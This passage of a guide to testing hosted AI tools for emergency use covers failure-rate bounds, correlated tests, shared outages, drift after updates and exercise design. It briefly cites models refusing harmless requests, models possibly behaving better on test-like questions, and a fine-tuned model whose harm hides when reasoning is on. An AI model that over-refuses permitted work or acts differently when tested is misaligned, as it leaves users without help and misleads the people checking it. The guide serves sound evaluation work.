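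Ten clean tests give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, but that is not necessarily the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a cautious figure in later calculations can backfire. In the earlier example of a fallback, where an incident is 20% likely each year and a failure costs $2 million, a 26% failure rate implies an expected loss of $104,000 a year. If the office instead starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, ten clean tests give an average estimate of about 8%, and the expected loss falls to $33,000. Using the higher figure, the office could easily pay too much for its fallback.

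Winkler and colleagues recommend starting with an estimate based on what is already known, such as how similar tools have performed, and updating it with the test results. This makes good use of a small number of tests, but a vendor and a sceptical buyer may start with very different estimates. The upper bound is better for checking a vendor's claim because it does not depend on a starting estimate.

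### When sixty tests count as twenty

All these figures assume that the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict the next. Refusal tests often break this assumption. Suppose a poison centre takes 12 old cases and writes each in five ways, making 60 prompts. If the model answers a question about a swallowed pesticide, it will probably also answer that question when it is worded slightly differently.

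Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation between 0 and 1. At 0, each variant is as informative as a new case, and at 1, the extra variants add nothing. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 prompts carry about as much information as

60 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 20

independent ones. If all 60 succeed, the upper bound is therefore about 14%, not 5%.

The centre cannot measure the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to compare. The cautious choice is to count only the 12 cases, which gives a bound of 22%. Variants can still help find wording that sets off a filter, but 60 different cases would support a much stronger claim for about the same number of requests.

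Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, followed this rule in a study of how models' behaviour changes after further training. Most of the questions came in six wordings, and Kaplan counted each question, not each wording, as the independent unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for the same correction. Kaplan cites work finding that standard errors in typical tests of language models are 40 to 60% too small, which suggests that many researchers leave out this correction or make similar mistakes. Counting every test four times would make the standard error half its proper size.

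The same programme also tests some links in the chain more often than others. Suppose a county runs one drill a month for a year, with five different messages in each drill and six officers taking turns, and everything works.

| Link | Independent tests in the year | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model translates the message | 60 messages | 5% |
| The officer can sign in and the software runs | 12 nights | 22% |
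| The officer can do the task | 6 people | 39% |

The last row counts each officer once, which slightly understates the evidence because a second drill with the same person adds some information. But it would be badly misleading for the county to report "60 successful tests" of the whole chain. Sending a hundred more messages through the same account on the same night would hardly change the lower two rows.

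### Backups that fail together

Independence matters most when an organization relies on a backup. If two hosted tools each fail in 10% of incidents, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that both will fail in only 1%. Now suppose that in 3% of incidents something disables both, and that in the rest each fails for its own reasons about 7% of the time. Each tool still fails in about 10% of incidents, but both fail in

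0.03 + 0.97 × 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5% of them. A third tool with the same weakness lowers this only to 3.0%. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, and adding more of the same kind of backup does not protect against it.

Hosted models have already failed at the same time. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, took ChatGPT offline. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) says that Claude reportedly had problems too, and that the downtime lasted about five and a half hours. The two services may have been down together for less time than that, since Cloudflare (2025) reports that its main traffic was mostly back to normal more than two and a half hours before the outage ended. If two services were each down for 1% of the year and failed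 independently, they would be down together for only about 53 minutes a year. Even with a shorter overlap, this one fault could have caused as much shared downtime as independent failures would in several years.

Two companies may also share a data centre. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the model made by SpaceX's AI division, had overlapping disruptions. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that single outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. SpaceX had been renting its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, its competitor, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* (杨), a Chinese financial news report, says that construction work had affected a power line serving a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. SpaceX said that the failure took some Grok models offline and affected tenants including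 Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI blamed a routing error for its first disruption that morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that all three companies' outages had the same cause. Still, a customer who chose Claude with Grok as a fallback would probably not have known that one damaged power line could affect both.

Rules can also cause two models to fail together, as when the export order of June 2026 removed two Anthropic models at once. Two providers might independently decide to block the same kind of attack code. An office can check for this by sending the same 100 requests to a model from each provider. If each model refuses ten requests and six of them are the same, 6% of the requests get no answer from either model. Multiplying the two 10% refusal rates would give 1%, but that assumes the refusals are independent.

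Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even with models from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that a GPT model and several Claude models shared some errors, but the sample of 46 questions was too small to support firm conclusions.

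These studies measured wrong answers to exam questions, not refusals or bad translations. They are still a good reason not to let a second model replace the Vietnamese speaker who checks the flood warning. If the first model mistranslates "evacuate", the second may miss the error.

### When old results stop counting

Fifty-nine clean tests in March support a claim about the system as it was in March. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study that tested a version of ChatGPT twice under the same model name, two months apart. It found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

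It takes many cases to detect a moderate change. Suppose a model used to refuse 5% of legitimate requests, and the office wants to know if an update has raised the rate. When researchers calculate how many cases they need, by convention they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and a 20% chance of missing a real change. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does this kind of calculation.

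| Refusal rate after the update | Independent cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 435 |
| 15% | About 140 |
| 30% | About 35 |

With 20 cases for each version, a rise in the refusal rate from 5% to 15% would mean an average of one refusal before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. A much larger change, such as the rise in refusals of harmless protein requests from 33% in Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% in 4.7, would show up with about 20 independent cases for each version.

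Sending the same cases to both versions can reduce the number needed, because a hard case is hard for both and only the cases where their responses differ count. Suppose six responses changed, all from an answer to a refusal. If the update had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely in either direction, and the chance of all six going in the same direction would be about 3%. If the new version refuses everything the old one did plus another 10% of requests, about 80 paired cases are enough to detect the rise in refusals from 5% to 15%. If the two versions' refusals are unrelated, the office still needs about 140 cases, although it can use the same 140 for both.

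The provider may withdraw the old version, so the office has to save that version's answers before an update. The same model can also answer the same case differently from one run to the next. Kaplan therefore first compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. An office can do this by running its cases twice before an update.

Several kinds of event should prompt a new test, but not always a full one.

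| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or a switch to another default model | The full set of paired cases |
| A new or adjusted safety filter | The cases with the most alarming content, and a few complete jobs |
| A change to the standing instructions or the model's reasoning setting | The full set, with the new setting |
| A new contract, account type, key or sign-in method | A sign-in and one restricted request from each emergency account |
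| An update to the connecting software | One complete job, including a refused request and a blank answer |
| New staff or a new rota | The task, done by the people who are new to it |
| A provider's move to another cloud or data centre | The check for causes shared with the fallback |
| An unexplained refusal or outage in daily work | Whatever failed, several times |

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators sometimes shorten or switch off this step to save time and money. This setting is easy to overlook in testing. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. Kaplan caused the problem deliberately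 in a small model, so the result may not apply to large commercial ones. Still, an office that tests with one setting and works with another has little reason to rely on the test.

Since providers do not announce every change, an office also needs a small regular check. It could keep ten varied requests that the model has always answered and send them every week. If a new filter blocks 30% of such requests, there is a 97% chance that it will block at least one of the ten. If it blocks only 10%, each weekly check has about a one-in-three chance of missing the change.

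### What more tests cannot fix

A larger sample gives a more precise failure rate, but only for the mix of cases in the sample. Suppose a security team's tool fails on 1% of ordinary requests and on 40% of those containing real attack code. If attack code appears in 5% of the test requests, the tool will fail on about 3% of the test. In an investigation where 80% of the requests contain attack code, it will fail on about 32%. Testing 10,000 more requests in the original mix would only make the 3% estimate more precise.

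The same problem arises with scale. Jackson points out that an organization that can evacuate 50 people with one bus has not shown that it can empty a city. Repeating the small evacuation a hundred times would not show this either, because traffic jams and driver shortages appear only when thousands of people leave at once. Similarly, a hundred translations on quiet nights will not show what happens when every county on the river uses the same service in the same hour.

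Models may also respond differently to obvious test questions than to real ones. Kaplan checked for this and found that the questions that most resembled tests gave about the same results as the others, but could not rule out the effect. If a model does behave better in tests, more tests of the same kind will only make the office more confident in the wrong figure.

Nobody can draw a random sample of future disasters, so judging how closely the tests resemble the next one will always take some guesswork. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, suggest designing exercises around the ways a response can fail, so that people can learn something from the results about incidents quite unlike the one in the scenario. For example, a flood, a cyberattack or a construction accident can cut a county's connection to its hosted model. A drill that cuts the connection therefore tests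 part of the response to all three, even if the scenario mentions only the flood.

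## Designing a test programme from exercise doctrine

Emergency managers already have a detailed method for planning exercises, and most of it also works for AI tools. In the United States, this method is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*. The current version dates from January 2020, and FEMA reviews it every six years or as needed, so a review is due about now. In June, FEMA was asking to keep using the accompanying forms (Federal Register, 2026).

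An imaginary network of four hospitals is preparing for ransomware, malicious software that scrambles files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. Its nine security analysts use a hosted model, with the provider's approval for defensive work, to read logs and attack code. Their fallback is an open-weight model on a separate machine. If both models fail, they read the logs by hand.

### From an objective to a list of injects

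HSEEP starts with objectives, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. Each objective relates to a capability, something the organization must be able to do, and to a target that states the task, its size and a time limit. The hospital network could set this target:

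*Within 60 minutes of receiving logs from 40 computers, the analysts on duty give the incident commander a checked list of infected computers and stolen accounts.*

The target does not mention AI, because the commander needs the list regardless of how the analysts produce it. The network can then apply the same standard to the hosted model, the fallback and manual work.

The 60 minutes should be based on what the hospitals need, not on what the tool usually achieves. Suppose the laboratory can work on paper for four hours and restoring its computers takes two and a half. That leaves 90 minutes for the list, and the network reserves 30 of them in case the first attempt fails.

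The objective also determines the type of exercise. HSEEP suggests a discussion to review a new plan, and a drill or larger exercise to test whether staff can carry it out. The network might therefore hold a workshop to write its fallback procedure, then a drill to time it.

Planners set the objectives first, then choose a scenario that lets participants show what the planners want to measure. A narrow set of scenarios can distort the whole programme. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. For government planning, it proposes choosing a few yes-or-no conditions and writing a scenario for every combination.

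The hospital network could vary three conditions: whether the internet works, whether the evidence contains attack code, and whether the attack comes outside office hours. These give eight combinations. The network cannot afford eight large exercises, but it can avoid repeating the easiest one, a weekday morning with a working connection and harmless logs. Mengesha and colleagues have only piloted their method, rating 13 of 65 government capabilities before they ran out of staff time, so it is a reasonable guess that the method would help a hospital, but this has not been shown.

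The planners then write a timed list of events, which HSEEP calls the master scenario events list. Each entry gives the time, the sender, the recipient, the message, the expected response and the objective it serves. Controllers, the staff who run the exercise, deliver these messages, called injects. If the participants miss an expected action, a controller can deliver a contingency inject to give them another chance. In a readiness test, the controller should first let the time limit pass and record a failure, or the extra prompt will make the result look better than it was.

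Evaluators watch the exercise using a guide that lists the target and critical tasks. Immediately afterwards, participants hold a meeting called a hotwash to discuss what went well and what went badly, and controllers and evaluators hold their own debrief. The evaluators then draft an after-action report. At a later meeting, the organizations involved agree on an improvement plan, which gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

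Other guidance follows much the same pattern. ISO's *Societal security* (2013), the international standard for exercises, covers planning, conducting and improving them in any kind of organization. ISO confirmed it as current in 2022 and sells it for 159 Swiss francs, while HSEEP is free. The World Health Organization puts more emphasis on continuity, and its *National Health Simulation Exercise Programme* urges countries to replace occasional drills with a permanent programme. WHO (2026) describes how Ukraine trained facilitators in August 2024, held a tabletop exercise on a nuclear power plant emergency the next month, and then ran a series of further exercises. The tabletop exercise revealed coordination bottlenecks and a need for more local drills. WHO gives no times or scores that would show whether later exercises went better. A permanent programme still suits AI tools well because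 they change so often.

### What an AI tool adds

HSEEP's evaluators mainly record what people say and do. With an AI tool, they also need a record of the system itself. The network should record the model name that the provider's system returns, the reasoning setting, the standing instructions, the version of the connecting software and the type of account. For the fallback, it can record a checksum, a short code, calculated from the model file, that changes if anyone alters the file.

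The software should also save every request and response exactly as sent and received, including blank answers and error codes. An infected server might be left off the final list because the model missed it, the software cut off the end of the answer, or an analyst skipped a line. These faults need different repairs, and the saved response will show which one occurred.

Repeated runs matter more for a model than for most equipment, because the same request can produce different answers. According to WHO, some drills repeat an activity several times in a short period to reinforce good practice. Repeating a request to a model instead shows how much its answers vary. Suppose a model finds all 12 infected computers in two runs but only nine in the third. The average is a respectable 11, but in an emergency the analysts may run the request only once and get the nine, so the network should also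 report the worst run.

Finally, evaluators need to know the right answer. HSEEP calls for evaluators with subject expertise and for a "ground truth" document that keeps the scenario's details consistent. Expertise may not be enough to spot a plausible mistake in a long list. An analyst who worked on the original incident should therefore write an answer key before anyone runs the model, and a second analyst should check it.

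### The five stages

The network starts with a desk test that takes little staff time and works up to a large exercise. HSEEP recommends this kind of progression but does not require a fixed order. After a model update, for example, the network can repeat the desk test without calling out the ambulances again. The pass marks and staff hours below are illustrative.

| Stage | What it tests | Pass mark | Staff hours |
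|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bench test | Whether the models will do the work, and do it correctly | For 27 of 30 cases, at least one model gives a complete and correct list in all three runs | 80 |
| 2. Access drill | Whether each analyst can reach the tool at night | A usable answer within 15 minutes | 15 |
| 3. Unannounced switch | How long the team goes without a working model | 20 minutes from the first failed request | 10 |
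| 4. Functional exercise | Whether the tool helps a team under pressure | A list within 60 minutes, with no more errors than a team working by hand | 130 |
| 5. Full-scale exercise | Whether the list changes what the hospitals do | The commander acts on it within 15 minutes | 35 extra |

In the first stage, the bench test, the network collects 40 of its own past incidents, such as infected laptops and stolen passwords, choosing as many as it can that contain real attack code. It locks ten away for later. Before sending anything to a provider, an analyst replaces patients' names and passwords with invented ones in the same format, and a colleague searches the files for any real ones that remain. They leave the attack commands unchanged so that the test can show whether those set off a filter. The analysts keep the attack code in a locked archive and open it only on a computer that cannot reach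 the hospitals' systems. The privacy officer checks how long the provider will keep the material.

Running 30 cases three times on each of two models produces 180 answers, but the test still has only 30 independent cases. If the hosted model refuses six cases and the fallback handles all six correctly, the two models can pass as a pair. The network then knows which kinds of material to send straight to the fallback.

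**Stage 2 is the access drill.** At 2:40 on a Sunday morning, an organizer phones the analyst on call and asks for an analysis of a short piece of attack code. Ransomware could disable the hospitals' email, shared files and normal sign-in system, so the analyst has to use an emergency account on a spare laptop with a mobile connection. The sample should be one that the provider's standard safeguards would block, so the drill also checks the approval. Over a few months, the organizer calls all nine analysts, because one person's account may work while another's has expired. If the organizer has to supply a forgotten password, the attempt counts as a failure.

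Stage 3 is an unannounced switch to the fallback tool. On a day without a real incident, an administrator blocks the hosted tool while an analyst is using it for routine work. The supervisor knows about the test and can restore the tool immediately if a real alert arrives. An evaluator separately measures how long the analyst takes to give up on the hosted tool and how long it takes to get an answer from the fallback. A clear rule about when to stop rewording a refused request would shorten the first time, while faster equipment or simpler sign-in would shorten the second.

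**Stage 4: the functional exercise.** Two teams of three work in separate rooms on the same simulated attack, one with the tool and one without. The other three analysts keep watch over the real hospitals. A single comparison could mislead, because one team may simply be better. The teams therefore swap conditions and work on a second set of logs. Suppose these are the times to a finished list:

| | Logs A | Logs B |
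|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 50 minutes, with the tool | 80 minutes, without it |
| Team 2 | 95 minutes, without it | 65 minutes, with the tool |

If the exercise had stopped after Logs A, the tool would have appeared to save 45 minutes. Over both sets, the teams averaged 57.5 minutes with the tool and 87.5 without it, a saving of 30 minutes. The other 15 minutes came from Team 1 being the faster team. Two teams are too few for a firm estimate, and Team 1 may have learned from the tool's answers what to look for in the second set. The evaluators also have to check the lists against the answer key, because a fast list that omits an infected server could do more harm than a slow one. The team without the tool gets useful practice in the manual method.

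**Stage 5: the full-scale exercise.** The tool is now a small part of an event in which wards switch to paper, ambulances go to other hospitals and managers talk to the police. Too much else is happening to measure the model's accuracy well, but the exercise can show whether the analysts have time to use the tool, whether their list reaches the commander, and whether the commander trusts it enough to disconnect a working computer. The evaluators record when the list was ready, when the commander saw it and what the commander then ordered.

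### Six injects for an AI tool

The network compares the teams in the morning, without any planned failures. In the afternoon, both teams use the tool and the controllers start to break it. If both parts ran at once, nobody could tell whether the tool or the controllers had caused a slow result.

Because controllers cannot make a real model refuse or make a mistake on schedule, they place a small relay program between the analysts' software and the model. The relay can return a stored refusal or an altered answer. The stored refusal should be an exact copy of a real one from Stage 1, even if that was an empty screen. FEMA's *Exercise Plan (ExPlan)* (2020), a template for organizers, also provides for simulators, who play people outside the exercise such as reporters and relatives. Here a simulator plays the provider's support desk.

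The network starts with the refusal that the Cloud Security Alliance recommends rehearsing, then adds other failures that have affected hosted tools. Its pass marks are again only illustrative.

| Time | Inject | Expected action | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:05 p.m. | **Refusal midway:** the model stops after eight of twelve log files | Keep the finished part, mark four files as unread and send them to the fallback | Minutes until a usable answer on those files | 20, and nobody calls the partial list complete |
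| 1:35 p.m. | **Weaker model:** another model answers, and the label on the screen changes | Notice the label and recheck the answers | Unchecked answers that reach the commander | None |
| 2:05 p.m. | **Confident error:** the tool lists the backup server as clean, although the log shows the intruder signing in | Check the original log before anyone restores files from that server | Whether the error reaches the commander | Both teams catch it |
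| 2:30 p.m. | **Expired credential:** the hosted tool rejects the emergency key | Work on the fallback while a second administrator issues a new key | Minutes without any working model | 10 |
| 2:55 p.m. | **Provider suspension:** the "support desk" reports that it has suspended the account for suspicious activity | One analyst appeals while the others move the work | Minutes until all waiting files are with the fallback | 15 |
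| 3:10 p.m. | **Overloaded capacity:** the fallback takes ten times as long for each file | Put the most important servers first and read other logs by hand | Share of those servers examined within 60 minutes | All |

The last two injects, suspension and overload, are best run together. When a provider suspends an account, all the waiting work goes to the fallback, which may never have handled more than one request at a time. A network that tests the two separately could pass both tests and still fail when they happen at once.

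Missing some pass marks matters more than missing others. Taking 12 minutes instead of 10 to replace a key is a small problem, but telling the commander that an infected backup is clean could lead the hospitals to restore the ransomware along with their files. A team that makes that mistake even once should fail the exercise.

### One finding, one correction and two retests

In the network's first unannounced switch, the analyst takes 41 minutes, against a pass mark of 20. The saved log records nine minutes rewording the refused request, five phoning a colleague, 23 looking for the fallback's password, and four waiting for the answer.

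HSEEP tells evaluators to keep asking why a problem happened until they reach the root cause. The analyst could not find the password because the engineer who installed the machine had saved it in a personal folder on the shared drive. The engineer did that because nobody had decided where emergency passwords should be kept. The evaluator also notices that ransomware would probably have encrypted the shared drive, so in a real attack the analyst might never have found the password.

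Reminding everyone where the password is would be a weak correction. HSEEP's own example is not much better. To address confusion about who does what in a chemical emergency, it proposes a seminar and sets deadlines for planning it and identifying whom to invite, but no date for holding it. It also includes no measure of whether the confusion ends. Elsewhere, HSEEP says that organizations should have a system for validating completed corrections, and the hospital network builds this into its plan.

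| Part of the improvement plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The switch to the fallback took 41 minutes, including 23 to find the password |
| Basic cause | The network had no rule for storing emergency passwords |
| Correction | Put a printed copy in a sealed envelope in each hospital's command room, and replace it after every use |
| Owner | Head of computer infrastructure, with a named deputy |
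| Deadline | January 15 |
| Retest | An unannounced switch at night by a different analyst before February 15, with a pass mark of 20 minutes |

The first retest takes 33 minutes. The envelope is in the right place, but the command room is locked and the security guard has to look for the key. The network gives on-call analysts access to the room and tests again two weeks later. It closes the finding only after a third analyst finishes in 14 minutes. If the plan had required only that somebody put an envelope in the room, the network would have closed the finding in January with the fault still there.

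Many exercise programmes seem to fail to act on their findings at this point. For *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies*, Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Iranian health managers who had run exercises. The managers described problems including missing correction plans, weak evaluation tools, frequent turnover of managers, and leaders who treated drills as a performance. The researchers chose the managers for their experience, so the interviews don't measure how common each problem is, but turnover is a good reason to assign each correction to a job title and a deputy as well as to a person.

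Under HSEEP, evaluators should also observe without attributing mistakes to individuals. This isn't fully possible when only one analyst is on call, but the network can still promise not to use the times in staff appraisals. Otherwise, analysts may start warning one another about the next drill.

### Costs and hazards

The five stages take 270 staff hours in this example. In the Federal Register notice, FEMA estimates that state, local and tribal governments spend 14,458 hours a year on 471 sets of exercise paperwork, at a cost of $1.28 million. At that rate, about $89 an hour, the hospital programme would cost roughly $24,000. In the earlier example, raising the fallback's reliability from 50% to 90% was worth $48,000 a year, so a programme that achieved this would pay for itself. Later years should cost less because the network can reuse its answer keys and procedures.

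A small hospital could not spare 270 hours. It would probably learn the most per hour from Stages 2 and 3, which take 25 hours here and can expose expired accounts, missing passwords and unclear instructions. It could add about ten bench cases and share the larger exercises with its neighbours. It could also write shorter reports, since HSEEP lets organizers choose the length and format, and a one-page record with a log attached is enough for a drill.

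An intruder would find both the test material and the after-action report useful, because the first contains details of past attacks and the second records exactly which defences failed. The network should keep both off its ordinary shared drive, limit who can open them, and delete the copies made for each exercise. It can share general lessons with other hospitals, such as "store the password offline", without revealing which of its own weaknesses it has not yet fixed.

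After Hawaii's false missile alert, no organizer should rely on a spoken warning alone to keep people from mistaking a drill for a real event. HSEEP calls for every exercise document and message to be marked as part of an exercise. The relay program can remove this mark from requests so that it doesn't influence the model, then put it back on every answer people see. The exercise computers should not have permission to disconnect a real server or message real patients.

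If real ransomware strikes during the exercise, participants may make the opposite mistake and take the first alarm for another inject. The network therefore needs a code phrase that stops the exercise at once, and the three analysts watching the real systems must be able to use it without asking permission. HSEEP requires organizers to plan for such a halt.

The AI provider could also mistake the exercise for misuse, especially if a burst of attack code comes from a rarely used account at three in the morning. Before the bench test, the network should check that its approval covers testing and tag each request with the user who sent it, to reduce the risk that everyone loses access. Telling the provider the date in advance would be safer still, but the provider might then treat the account more leniently than in a real attack. The network could give notice of large exercises and rely on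 its ordinary approval for small drills.

**Tuning the tool to its own exercise.** Suppose the tool handles 21 of the 30 bench cases. An engineer rewrites its standing instructions, reruns the cases, and keeps adjusting until it handles 29. The network then tries the ten cases it had held back, and the tool handles seven, the same 70% rate as before the changes. This strongly suggests that the engineer mostly taught the tool to pass the original 30 cases, though ten cases are too few to prove that the changes achieved nothing.

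Once the engineer has seen the ten cases, the network can no longer use them as a fresh check and has to replace them with new incidents. Its analysts will supply these in their ordinary work if they save the evidence and write an answer key each time. Exercises for people need new material too. Analysts who remember that the backup server was infected last year will check it this year, so the controllers should plant the next error somewhere else.
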